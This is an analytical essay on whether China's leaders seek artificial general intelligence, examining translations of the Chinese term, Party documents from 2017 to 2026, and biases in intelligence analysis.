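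Alibaba's Eddie Wu says the loop has to close this way because existing data, however much there is, contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns from it alone will eventually run out of things to learn. A system working in the world keeps producing new data, and could in time use it to improve its own training and design. This loop is much slower than one that runs entirely in software, because a robot has to wait for things to happen in the physical world.

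Qian thinks circumstances helped produce this theory. Chinese companies are short of compute, which would be crippling if automated coding were the main route to AGI. If robots, factories and data from real use matter more, as this theory holds, China's manufacturing base is an advantage and its chip industry has time to catch up. Qian suspects that necessity, government policy and sincere belief developed together. American theories similarly suit American circumstances, since the United States has plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

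The movement also comes largely from below, from scientists who want AGI and present their work as a contribution to official goals such as the AI+ initiative. Some of their ideas have reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks that processing data isn't enough for AGI, and that a machine must also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The Politburo heard his briefing, but that doesn't commit it to his views.

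Qian concludes that if Beijing does decide to race, it won't necessarily try to build the software superintelligence that American labs have in mind. Qian also concludes that Chinese labs may already be doing things an American would call steps towards AGI without describing them that way, as the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax did. An analyst who searches Chinese documents for "recursive self-improvement" will miss this work. Jervis cites a relevant experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a red spade. The subjects took longer to recognize these than ordinary cards, and at first some mistook them for ordinary ones. People who had identified one trick card spotted the next much faster.

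The argument is persuasive about vocabulary, but less persuasive that China has a distinctive route. Qian admits there is no consensus. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and Yao thinks large models will remain the foundation for everything that follows. Google DeepMind also builds world models. Nearly all the leading Chinese companies are investing heavily in coding agents, as one would expect if they were following the American route as far as their chips allowed.

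Robots may not get China around its chip shortage either. Graylin and colleagues found that the real constraint on Chinese robotics is software and training, the part most exposed to limits on compute. Unitree, a leading robot maker, made only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and does limited work on software and training. If AGI requires feedback from robots on a very large scale, it is probably some time away.

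### Assuming that China is too different

The opposite error is to assume that China's leaders are so unlike Americans that they couldn't want what American labs want. Huang's essay could encourage this. He argues that China is better at scaling up inventions than at making original breakthroughs, because its culture has an old tradition of learning for practical use but none of pursuing knowledge for its own sake. Readers could easily conclude that AGI has little appeal to China's leaders.

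Yet Huang also calls AI "by no means an ordinary technology" and compares it to an operating system for future society. He wrote the essay partly to argue with other people in China, so culture has not settled the matter there. He thinks the state should not spend so disproportionately on basic research, and he criticises scholars with a "blind" confidence that China can already build a technological system to rival America's.

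Zhu objected to the same contrast on Chinese television, complaining that the media present America as reaching for the stars with AGI while China sticks to AI+. He wants AGI himself, and he regards Tong Tong, a virtual child who does household chores, as the first AGI agent. He taught at American universities for many years, and Shen Xiangyang, another Chinese critic of language models, was an executive vice president at Microsoft. Their objections closely resemble those of Western sceptics and concern engineering, a subject on which people change their minds when something works.

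One source of this mistake is the fundamental attribution error, which the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes as the tendency to put too much weight on people's character and too little on their situation. In a well-known experiment, students made up obscure questions on subjects they knew and put them to other students. Onlookers knew this but still judged the questioners far more knowledgeable than the students who answered. A China specialist who attributes the interest in robots to Chinese culture may be making the same error if the cause is a shortage of chips. The cause matters for forecasting because a chip shortage can end much faster than a cultural tradition.

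Strategists can also go wrong by taking an adversary's values only partly into account. In 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that Soviet leaders valued the regime's own sources of power as well as their people's lives, so the United States had to be able to destroy the army, the internal security forces and the Communist Party. Jervis agreed that strategy should start from what the Soviets valued, but thought Brown had stopped reasoning at a convenient point. If Soviet leaders believed what they said about popular support, they might expect the Party to re-form after a war, just as American leaders expected democracy to survive the loss of the government.

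Many China specialists think the Party's need for control will make it wary of AGI. They may be right, but the Party might instead think that it could control AGI, or that AGI would strengthen its control.

Heuer gives an example of specialists who relied too heavily on a general rule. In the late 1970s, most experts on Iran reasoned that an authoritarian ruler with loyal security forces would use them if threatened, and would survive. This reasoning was sensible, but it kept the experts confident in the Shah for months after strong evidence against his survival had built up.

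A plausible reading of a closed regime can still be wrong. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of Jervis's later book on intelligence failures, reports his view that when American agencies estimated Iraq's weapons, their interpretation of Saddam Hussein's motives was much more plausible than the alternatives. Jervis thought their real failure was to present it with such certainty.

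### What would change an analyst's mind?

Heuer and Jervis both recommend deciding in advance what evidence would count against one's view, because otherwise it is too easy to explain the evidence away when it arrives. Heuer cites a study of five surprise attacks in which analysts had reports of preparations that contradicted their broader assumptions. In all five cases, the analysts favored their assumptions over the reports.

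His method is to list every serious hypothesis and ask how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Even a large amount of evidence is of little use if it fits them all. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor tell which illness it is. The table applies the method to some evidence that might come out of China.

| Possible evidence | China is racing to AGI | China wants AGI but is in no hurry | China mainly wants applications |
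|---|---|---|---|
| More state money for chips and data centres | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| More subsidies for robots | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Orders to ministries to prepare for AGI by a date a few years away | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Scarce chips moved from factories and online services to one frontier project | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Binding limits on automated AI research that slow Chinese labs | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |

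Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chance that China is racing at 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. Chip subsidies might be 95 per cent likely if China is racing and 90 per cent likely if it isn't. Learning of them multiplies the odds by 95/90, which raises the estimate only to about 21 per cent. Now suppose outsiders would have a 40 per cent chance of learning that Beijing had moved scarce chips to one frontier project if China were racing, and a 2 per cent chance if it weren't. Reliable news of such a move would multiply the original odds by 20 and raise the estimate from 20 to 83 per cent. Finding no sign of one would lower it from 20 to about 13 per cent.

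The absence of a visible national project is some evidence against a race, but it can't rule one out, because Beijing might keep the project secret. Heuer similarly distinguishes an unproven hypothesis from a disproved one. Before India's 1998 test, the agencies reported no indication that a test was coming soon, but the lack of signs didn't show that India would hold back.

A technologist who thinks China is racing should be able to name something China could do, or fail to do, that would suggest otherwise, and a China specialist who doubts it should be able to say what kind of order from Beijing would be convincing evidence of a race. Heuer warns that analysts who can't think of anything that would change their minds may be too entrenched to see the evidence against their views.

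Qian's argument suggests another test, which doesn't require knowing what the Politburo thinks. If Chinese companies obtain a much larger supply of advanced chips, through domestic production or looser export controls, and keep investing in robots and world models, that will suggest they believe in the physical route to AGI. If they instead put most of the new compute into larger language models and automated AI research, the physical route will look more like a way of coping with the shortage, and Silicon Valley will have been closer to right about what Chinese labs want than it now seems.

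## How China specialists read Party documents and the Chinese term for AGI

Outsiders can't ask the Politburo what it expects of AGI, so they study the plans, notices, newspaper articles and readouts (short summaries of leaders' meetings) that it publishes. China specialists read these texts in broadly similar ways, but they agree less about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which some translate as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI". Chinese officials have been promoting AGI for years if the first translation is right, but have hardly mentioned it if the second is.

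### How to read an official text

The method comes down to five questions:

- Who issued the text, and who has to obey it?
- Which of its words are new, compared with earlier texts on the subject?
- How much space does the subject get, and where?
- How do Party newspapers explain the text afterwards?
- Does anyone get money, a target, a deadline or a better chance of promotion?

Official documents are easier to rank by authority because officials cite their superiors in them. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) cites the requirements of the Party's Central Committee. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued a three-year action plan to carry out the State Council's plan, concentrating on manufacturing, which is the ministry's responsibility. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* contains an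 English translation of the ministry's plan. Standards from government think tanks rank lower. According to DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’*, they are generally non-binding, though companies can use them as guidance. A speech by a company's chief executive has no official standing.

Comparing a text with older ones can show that a striking phrase is ordinary. Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI resembles earlier official language. The State Council opened its 2017 plan with the aim of seizing a "major strategic opportunity" and building a "first-mover advantage", and in 2018 Xi called AI a lever for seizing the initiative in global technological competition. Johnson takes the 2025 call as a tacit endorsement of AGI after DeepSeek's success, but much of its language was about eight years old, so it is poor evidence that DeepSeek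 changed Xi's mind about AGI.

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) interpret "first-mover advantage" as implying an ever-widening gap between China and its rivals, because AI is expected to produce better versions of itself. The State Council did not give this reason in the plan's opening passage, where the phrase appears alongside the aim of making China an innovative nation.

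A specialist may go through the Party's main newspaper page by page to see where stories are placed, as the newsletter Tracking People's Daily does in *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). The newsletter's headline that day was about AI, but the newspaper's front page covered the funeral of Song Ping, a Party elder, and his obituary filled page 4.

The length of a mention is harder to interpret. In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the original poster noted that the March 2026 plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and concluded that its drafters probably didn't understand what the term means. They may have understood it but considered AGI less important than the poster does. A short phrase can also matter a great deal if senior enough leaders use it. The Politburo's first published endorsement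 of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in April 2023, was a single clause, and Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes two policy documents that Beijing's city government issued in the following weeks.

Party newspapers often explain such clauses afterwards. In July 2023, People's Daily (2023) reprinted an *Economic Daily* article that quoted the Politburo and then gave advice on AI. The advice was conventional, and a provincial official could have followed it without considering human-level AI. The article recommended more public money, better digital infrastructure, more training, wider use of AI in the economy and public services, and tolerant but prudent regulation.

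*Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *People's Daily* in February 2025, is harder to interpret. Gao Wen, who wrote it, runs Pengcheng Laboratory, a Huawei partner, and once briefed Xi on AI. He described a transition from "weak AI to strong AI", which the Believer in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* treats as the rhetoric of a race. The article ran on page 9, in a series on Xi Jinping Thought, under a subtitle about understanding Xi's statements on AI. That placement gives it more weight than a scientist's personal opinion, but it contains no instructions.

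Funding and targets are more informative than terminology, because someone has to act on them. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the projects in the industry ministry's "AGI" funding round aimed for data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. So the ministry wasn't funding a race to AGI, whatever it meant by the term. The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024) set a measurable target of increasing the province's compute by 50 per cent between 2025 and 2027, but this was for the AI industry in general, not AGI specifically.

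In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China looked for policy instruments in the latest five-year plan. She found a national network to pool computing power, oversight by local governments and a push to move businesses onto cloud services. From these she inferred that American export controls are making China get more out of the chips it has.

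A commenter in the LessWrong discussion adds that the Party usually ties the promotion of provincial leaders to the five-year plan, so including a phrase in that plan commits resources in a way the 2017 plan did not. This is plausible, but an anonymous comment is weak evidence for it. It is also unclear how the Party would grade a governor on "exploring" paths to general AI. The 2017 plan, by contrast, set a measurable goal of more than 1 trillion yuan in output for the core AI industry by 2030.

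Beijing may still add details, including a budget, to the phrase on general AI in the 2026 plan. It was already promoting AI+ in 2024 but didn't issue the full directive until August 2025. In Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, analysts who had been waiting for the directive welcomed the "policy flesh" it added to the initiative.

### What the documents are for

The State Council addressed its 2017 AI plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, to provincial governments, ministries and its other agencies. In the covering notice, it told them to implement the plan conscientiously and marked the text for public release. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* says State Council papers have traditionally mobilised local governments and private companies quickly, though a plan doesn't guarantee success. But Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that Chinese technology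 companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets and the bureaucracy began "lurching into motion".

Ministries also use plans to compete with each other. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) saw the science ministry's new AI Plan Implementation Office as a way for ministry bureaucrats to take back influence over AI research from other ministries and the scientific academies. Some of the ambition in a plan may therefore come from an agency that wants a bigger role.

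Vague wording helps build consensus because people who disagree about AGI can all work under the same phrase. Officials who want better hospitals can claim to be doing what Beijing asked, and so can the scientists who, according to Qian in ChinaTalk, fit AGI research under AI+.

The texts are therefore limited evidence of what leaders privately believe. An instruction shows what leaders want officials to do, but not necessarily what those leaders expect to happen. A leader who thought AGI was fifty years away could still order research on it, and one who expected it in three years might keep quiet to avoid alarming Washington. The intended readers matter too. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) warned foreigners against treating the 2017 plan as a ploy for world domination, because the plan's Chinese drafters were mainly thinking about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare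 in an ageing country.

Briefings are somewhat better evidence of what officials believe. In 2018 the scientist Tan Tieniu lectured China's national legislators on AI, and DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* gives the lecture in English. It shows what the legislators heard, but not what they concluded.

### Where the Chinese term came from

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, popularised the term "AGI" in the early 2000s. Hannas and Chang told Kuo that Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence", for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI".

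Chinese writers didn't all adopt Wang's term. A few reverse the adjectives to match the English. In 2021 Alibaba used a slightly different form, *tongyongxing de rengong zhineng*, when it said it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) translated AGI as *qiang rengong zhineng*, or "strong AI", in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper on its safety risks. They warned that it could pose major risks to humanity, including from machines with an autonomous consciousness that people can't control.

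After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people began to apply Wang's term to large models. Zhang (2023), a mathematician at Peking University, wrote on 12 April 2023 that *tongyong rengong zhineng* needs so much compute and data that it could shut out independent developers, and that a country like China must have people who really build such models. The Politburo used the term later that month. In January 2024, Global Times (2024) called 2023 "year one" of *tongyong rengong zhineng* because of the birth of large models, so it presumably wasn't using the term to mean human-level AI.

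### The case for each translation

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the label "AGI" after examining hundreds of Chinese documents. They concluded that the Chinese term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether it ends up less capable than people, about as capable, or more capable. They approved of the Chinese word order because "general" describes the AI, whereas in English it describes the intelligence and invites comparison with human minds. But if Wang coined the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI, the word order is weak evidence of what Chinese writers mean.

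CSET's translators still followed that report in January 2025, when they translated an interview with Song-Chun Zhu. According to a note in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), they chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. The term suits this interview badly, though the rule may be sound, because Zhu says that general AI must align with human logical thinking, and he has designed a test for it inspired by tests for human infants.

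The best-known official evidence for translating the term as "general-purpose AI" is a *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo meeting of April 2023, which Chan quotes at length. The article contrasts specialised AI, which can complete only specific tasks, with general AI, which can combine text, images and speech and apply what it knows to new tasks. That sounds like a versatile chatbot. But the article adds that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as a person does, so supporters of the translation "artificial general intelligence" can cite it too.

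Hannas and Chang made a stronger claim in their interview with Kuo than they had in 2022. Their team had by then studied thousands of documents, and they said that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. An interpreters' glossary at the University of Hong Kong, *artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, similarly pairs the English term with *tongyong rengong zhihui*, the standard form of the Chinese term in Taiwan. The bracketed "AGI" is strong evidence against the idea that China has a wholly separate concept.

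The English abbreviation "AGI" is vague as well, so its use doesn't show that both sides have the same goal. *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* ("Is AGI the main direction for developing AI?"), published recently in a Chinese computing journal, recommends developing "data center AGI + specialized AI" side by side, and seems to use "AGI" to mean little more than AI that isn't specialised. Qian mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, and the Hong Kong glossary illustrates its entry with a news report that AGI already exists. Hannas and Chang also didn't tell Kuo how many of their documents came from scientists and how many from the leadership, and a scientist's use of "AGI" in brackets is weak evidence of what the Politburo means.

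The most detailed dispute is over the 2017 plan, which uses the term once, in a passage about mathematical models and theories. A LessWrong commenter recommends an article that denies the plan aimed at AGI and prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence". But the commenter calls the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and says that, going by the article, it could refer to something like AGI. Chan and Johnson both quote the passage. Chan translates the term there as "AGI", even though he thinks Beijing's documents mostly mean general-purpose AI. Johnson thinks they mean AGI but writes "general artificial intelligence".

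### One phrase, two intentions

The clause in the Politburo's readout of April 2023 was 要重视通用人工智能发展. It has at least two reasonable translations:

- "Attach importance to the development of general-purpose AI."
- "Attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence."

On the first reading, the leaders were setting industrial policy. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier, and they were telling officials to help Chinese companies build similar models. On the second reading, the most senior figures in the Party, the government and the army had put human-level AI on the national agenda, and a subsidy for data centres starts to look like preparation for it.

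Neither translation describes a race. The clause contains no date, no mention of a rival and no instruction to concentrate resources. In the same sentence, the Politburo uses the same verb to ask officials to attach importance to preventing risks. Even if the clause does refer to AGI, it shows only that the Politburo wants officials to take AGI seriously.

The readout of a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry called for officials to coordinate work on *tongyong da moxing*, or "general large models", alongside models for particular industries. Such general models already existed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving them away. Johnson nevertheless infers from the readout that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of China's industrial strategy.

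### What context can settle

Context often makes the meaning of these terms clear. Alibaba's Eddie Wu defined AGI in his speech as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and then described the superintelligence he expects to follow. Gao co-authored the 2021 paper that used "strong AI" for AGI, so he probably meant AGI, or something close to it, when he used those words in *People's Daily* four years later.

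Qian makes the best contextual argument about a national document. She thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017 but no longer is. In the 2026 five-year plan, officials are to "explore" paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, in the next sentence, to promote *tongyong da moxing* (general-purpose large models). If the first term meant only today's general-purpose models, the drafters would have had little reason to name both, or to treat one as something still to be found. This makes "AGI" the more likely translation there, but the drafters could also have meant AI that is more versatile than today's large models and still well short of human abilities.

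Native readers face the same difficulty. Yan (2024), in the philosophical essay *论通用人工智能之“通”*, distinguishes two senses of *tong* ("general") in general AI: not confined to a particular field, and similar to human intelligence. In the same journal, Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, observes that technical writers have not agreed on how to define or measure general AI, while promoters exaggerate what it will do for society. Liu advises policymakers to examine these different accounts carefully before acting on them.

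The Politburo's drafters may have chosen the phrase without deciding between its meanings, in which case no translation can settle which one they meant. Heide quotes the definition the state-run *Economic Daily* gave when it cited the Politburo's statement: "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The definition sets no threshold for any of the four, so it could describe a good chatbot or a superintelligence.

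## What China's central policy documents say about AGI, 2017 to 2026

Most of the argument over official documents concerns six national texts: the State Council's AI plan of 2017, Xi's Politburo study session on AI in 2018, a Politburo meeting in April 2023, a second study session in April 2025, the State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025, and the five-year plan of March 2026. The disputed term 通用人工智能, often translated as AGI, appears once each in the 2017 plan, the readout of the 2023 meeting and the five-year plan. The other three texts discuss AI without using the term, so any reference to AGI in them has to be inferred from other wording.

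Two articles from 2025 reach opposite conclusions. In May, Rinehart (2025) argued in *China's AI Strategy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, that China was racing to spread AI through its economy. In October, Johnson argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. Both quote Chinese leaders at some length, so readers can check how much of each conclusion comes from the leaders and how much from the author.

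### The 2017 plan and the 2018 study session

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center". None of the goals mentions AGI. The most ambitious technical goals are AI "with autonomous learning ability" by 2025, and major breakthroughs in fields such as brain-inspired and swarm intelligence by 2030. The numerical goals are for the size of the industry, such as growing related industries from 1 trillion yuan in 2020 to 10 trillion in 2030.

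The term itself appears in a list of basic research topics, in the item 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which Johnson translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He treats this item as part of the plan's definition of new-generation AI, though it is only a research topic. He also cites a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, this normally means performing well on examples outside the training data, which narrow systems such as a good spam filter can also do.

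Johnson is also inconsistent about the plan. He quotes the term from it but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" AGI by name. This matters because he relies on the plan to claim that the Party has always included AGI when it talks about the "frontier" of AI.

Other passages are stronger evidence of ambition. The State Council gives priority to basic research "that may trigger paradigmatic change in AI" and wants "transformational and disruptive breakthroughs", which a government interested only in better factories would have little need for. But under the heading "Market-Dominant", it also tells officials to "remain oriented toward application". The plan supports the modest conclusion that in 2017 the government was willing to have scientists study the theory of general AI as one topic among many.

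Xi chooses the topics for the Politburo's half-day study sessions, which are held nearly every month. In October 2018 he chose AI, and urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers" (勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区”). Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use the term AGI, but thinks the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions", citing Xi's call for disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. Xi took that wording almost unchanged from the 2017 plan, so it shows he endorsed the plan's research programme, not that he had added AGI to it. In the same speech, Xi described AI as a resource for industrial upgrading and higher productivity, goals that don't require AGI.

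The evidence of what other senior officials heard about AGI that year is more direct. Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the standing committee of the national legislature that human-level intelligence was the "grand ultimate goal of AI". But he said general AI was "still in its starting phase", and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps. He advised setting reasonable goals in stages, in DigiChina's translation. If the Politburo heard something similar, its members have known about AGI for years but have had little reason to hurry. But Tan spoke four years before ChatGPT appeared, so his lecture is a poor guide to what leaders think now.

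### The Politburo in April 2023 and April 2025

In the readout of its April 2023 meeting, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to the development of general AI (要重视通用人工智能发展). The meeting was about the economy, and the preceding sentence in the readout concerns electric vehicles, charging points and the power grid, which suggests that the Politburo was adding a promising industry to its list. A later *People's Daily* article explaining the term 通用人工智能 can be cited for either translation, and it can't show what Politburo members had in mind when they approved the phrase.

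Johnson leaves this meeting out and goes straight from 2018 to what he calls Xi's "next major intervention", in April 2025. This is odd, because the 2023 readout is the only one of the three Politburo texts that names general AI, and it would have strengthened his case. But it would also have complicated his story of steady movement towards AGI, since Xi didn't name general AI in 2025, after two years of rapid progress.

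Johnson and Rinehart quote different parts of the April 2025 readout. Johnson emphasises Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势) and his calls for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software that China controls. Rinehart emphasises the call in state television's headline to "maintain an application-oriented approach", and passages on upgrading traditional industries and on government procurement. Rinehart leaves out basic theory, while Johnson puts the passage about industry in a footnote and doesn't mention the application-oriented approach. Together, their extracts show that Xi wants both basic research and widespread use.

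Johnson makes two inferences to connect Xi's remarks to AGI. First, Xi spoke of "new-generation AI", a category that Johnson thinks has included general AI since 2017, but that reading again relies on a single item in a list of research topics. Second, Xi was speaking a few months after DeepSeek released R1, so Johnson interprets his remarks as "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". R1 may have persuaded Xi that AGI is attainable, but it may equally have persuaded him that Chinese companies could build cheap, useful models despite American export controls.

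### The AI+ opinions and the five-year plan

The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation (Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Their grandest passage lists among AI's effects a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" (生产力革命性跃迁) and deep changes to the relations of production. In Marxist theory, the relations of production are the arrangements by which people own and control economic activity, and changes in them mark new stages of society. Party writers also use Marxist vocabulary for ordinary economic policy, and electricity and the internet changed how people work too, so the passage need not refer to AGI. It could still reasonably be read as a sign that the State Council expects AI to do much more than improve office software.

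Johnson concludes that the State Council had "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but none of the phrases he quotes from the opinions contains the term AGI. They concern scientific foundation models, AI-native companies, agents sold as a service, and cooperation between people and machines in government. The term comes from Johnson's own descriptions, such as "AGI-adjacent capabilities". China could also meet the opinions' targets without getting any closer to AGI, because they are for the use of new intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

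The passage on science supports Johnson's view more. The State Council wants "AI-driven new paradigms of scientific research", and Cowhig's summary includes automated research and engineering. American companies hope for much the same from AGI. But the passage is about using AI in science generally, and an AI system could speed up chemistry research without being able to improve itself.

The March 2026 five-year plan, by contrast, names general AI. One sentence, which the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces in Chinese, encourages innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. It ends 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for" general AI. This is the best documentary evidence that China's leaders want AGI. As Qian argued, the drafters name general AI separately from the general-purpose large models that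 already exist. The plan appeared five months after Johnson's article, so he seems to have been right about the direction of policy even though he overread several documents. The wording closely resembles a phrase in measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023, so the national aim may have begun as a municipal one.

However, the plan's verb for general AI is "explore", which is weaker than the urgent language it uses elsewhere. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan, but general AI appears only once. He also finds military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and talk of winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society quotes a demand for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies".

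The government's annual work report, issued at the same time, doesn't mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the forum, concludes that AGI was important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual report. The omission is reasonable evidence against urgency, though one would expect an annual report to concentrate on what ministries can do in a year. Costigan also plausibly takes the word "paths" in the five-year plan to imply a goal some years away, but the plan gives no date.

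Costigan treats the term's inclusion as a cautious acknowledgement that AGI is worth pursuing, but her own translation, "general-purpose" AI, doesn't fit that reading well. If the drafters meant only the general-purpose AI that companies already sell, the phrase isn't evidence of any official interest in AGI.

### Frontier research and diffusion as two pillars

Johnson's best argument, which doesn't depend on any one quotation, is that frontier research and diffusion are two parts of one strategy, so asking whether Beijing wants AGI or applications is a false choice. Diffusion brings in money and growth, which help keep the Party legitimate. Frontier research gives China technology that foreigners can't cut off. The state builds data centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products.

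If he is right, Beijing's interest in AI applications isn't evidence that it doesn't want AGI. I think China specialists who cite AI+ as proof of indifference to AGI make this mistake.

 American companies, after all, sell chatbots and coding tools to pay for research on AGI.

The documents support both pillars, but only if the first pillar is frontier research in general. Johnson describes that pillar as "frontier breakthroughs to secure sovereign control of general intelligence". Xi and the State Council called for the breakthroughs, but "general intelligence" is mostly Johnson's addition. Most of these texts would read much the same if China's leaders wanted strong models but had no interest in AGI.

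A more careful case for AGI ambition would use only the texts that contain the term "general AI". General AI was one of a list of research topics in 2017, a clause in a Politburo readout in 2023 and an aim in the five-year plan in 2026. Its status has risen, and if the term means AGI, growing interest in AGI is the natural explanation. But this does not amount to a race, because none of the three passages includes a deadline for general AI or an instruction to concentrate resources on it.

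The application-first reading needs less inference, because the readout includes Xi's call for an application-oriented approach. But the ranking in Rinehart's subtitle, "Adoption Over AGI", is his own, since Xi never compares the two in the passages he quotes. Rinehart also cites ChinaTalk's account of the national legislature's 2024 session, where most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal. Delegates have little say over AI policy, and they met almost a year before DeepSeek released R1. According to the same account, some delegates had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" only a year earlier, so their opinions can change quickly.

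Rinehart begins with an audience question at a CNAS event, where Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi, listening to what American labs predict, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart sensibly replies that Chinese policymakers have other concerns. But Xi could care mainly about adoption and still find the American lead intolerable, because a country that is behind in AI has less to adopt.

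### The state security minister's essay

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace*, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants a system for preventing and controlling its risks. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, links the essay to the five-year plan's aim of modernising national security.

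Chen names six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. He is particularly worried about hostile forces using AI against China's political system and ideology, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). InfoQuest gives the examples of bots and deepfakes that spread political rumours and set people against each other, and AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems and writes malware to exploit them. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen doesn't mention human extinction.

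AI could already do all of these things when Chen wrote, so his essay is almost no evidence of whether he believes in AGI. It is much better evidence that the Party sees AI as a threat to its rule. This fits the argument of Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. But that need could make China go faster or slower, because a government that fears foreign AI has reason both to restrict what its citizens can use and to build AI as good as its rivals'.

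Chen wants security and development together. He summarises Xi's policy as using the state's power to mobilise the whole nation, relying on China's own technology and emphasising applications, with security as the "baseline requirement". His summary supports Johnson's view that state mobilisation and diffusion belong to one strategy, and Rinehart's view that official descriptions of the strategy put applications first. The summary includes no plan to build AGI.

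Chen's job as a security minister is to look for threats, and his ministry gains influence when other officials take those threats seriously. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents the essay as a call for quick action because technology is outpacing the law. Chen may well be expressing the leadership's priorities, but his ministry would have reason to make this argument even if he were not.

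### *Qiushi* and the fear of superintelligence

*Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, went further in an article on 16 November, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan thinks no outlet of such authority has used stronger language about existential risk.

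The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which might mean only a period of fast progress. "Explosion" seems the more likely meaning here, because fast progress alone wouldn't explain why AI would acquire goals of its own and endanger humanity.

The Party press had already covered superintelligence in January 2026, when People's Daily (2026) published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher in brain-inspired AI. Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush into irreversible danger. He warned against an "arms race" and thought that today's method of training models on human feedback would probably fail with superintelligence. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Zeng was giving his own opinion,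 but the editors of the Party's main newspaper were willing to print it.

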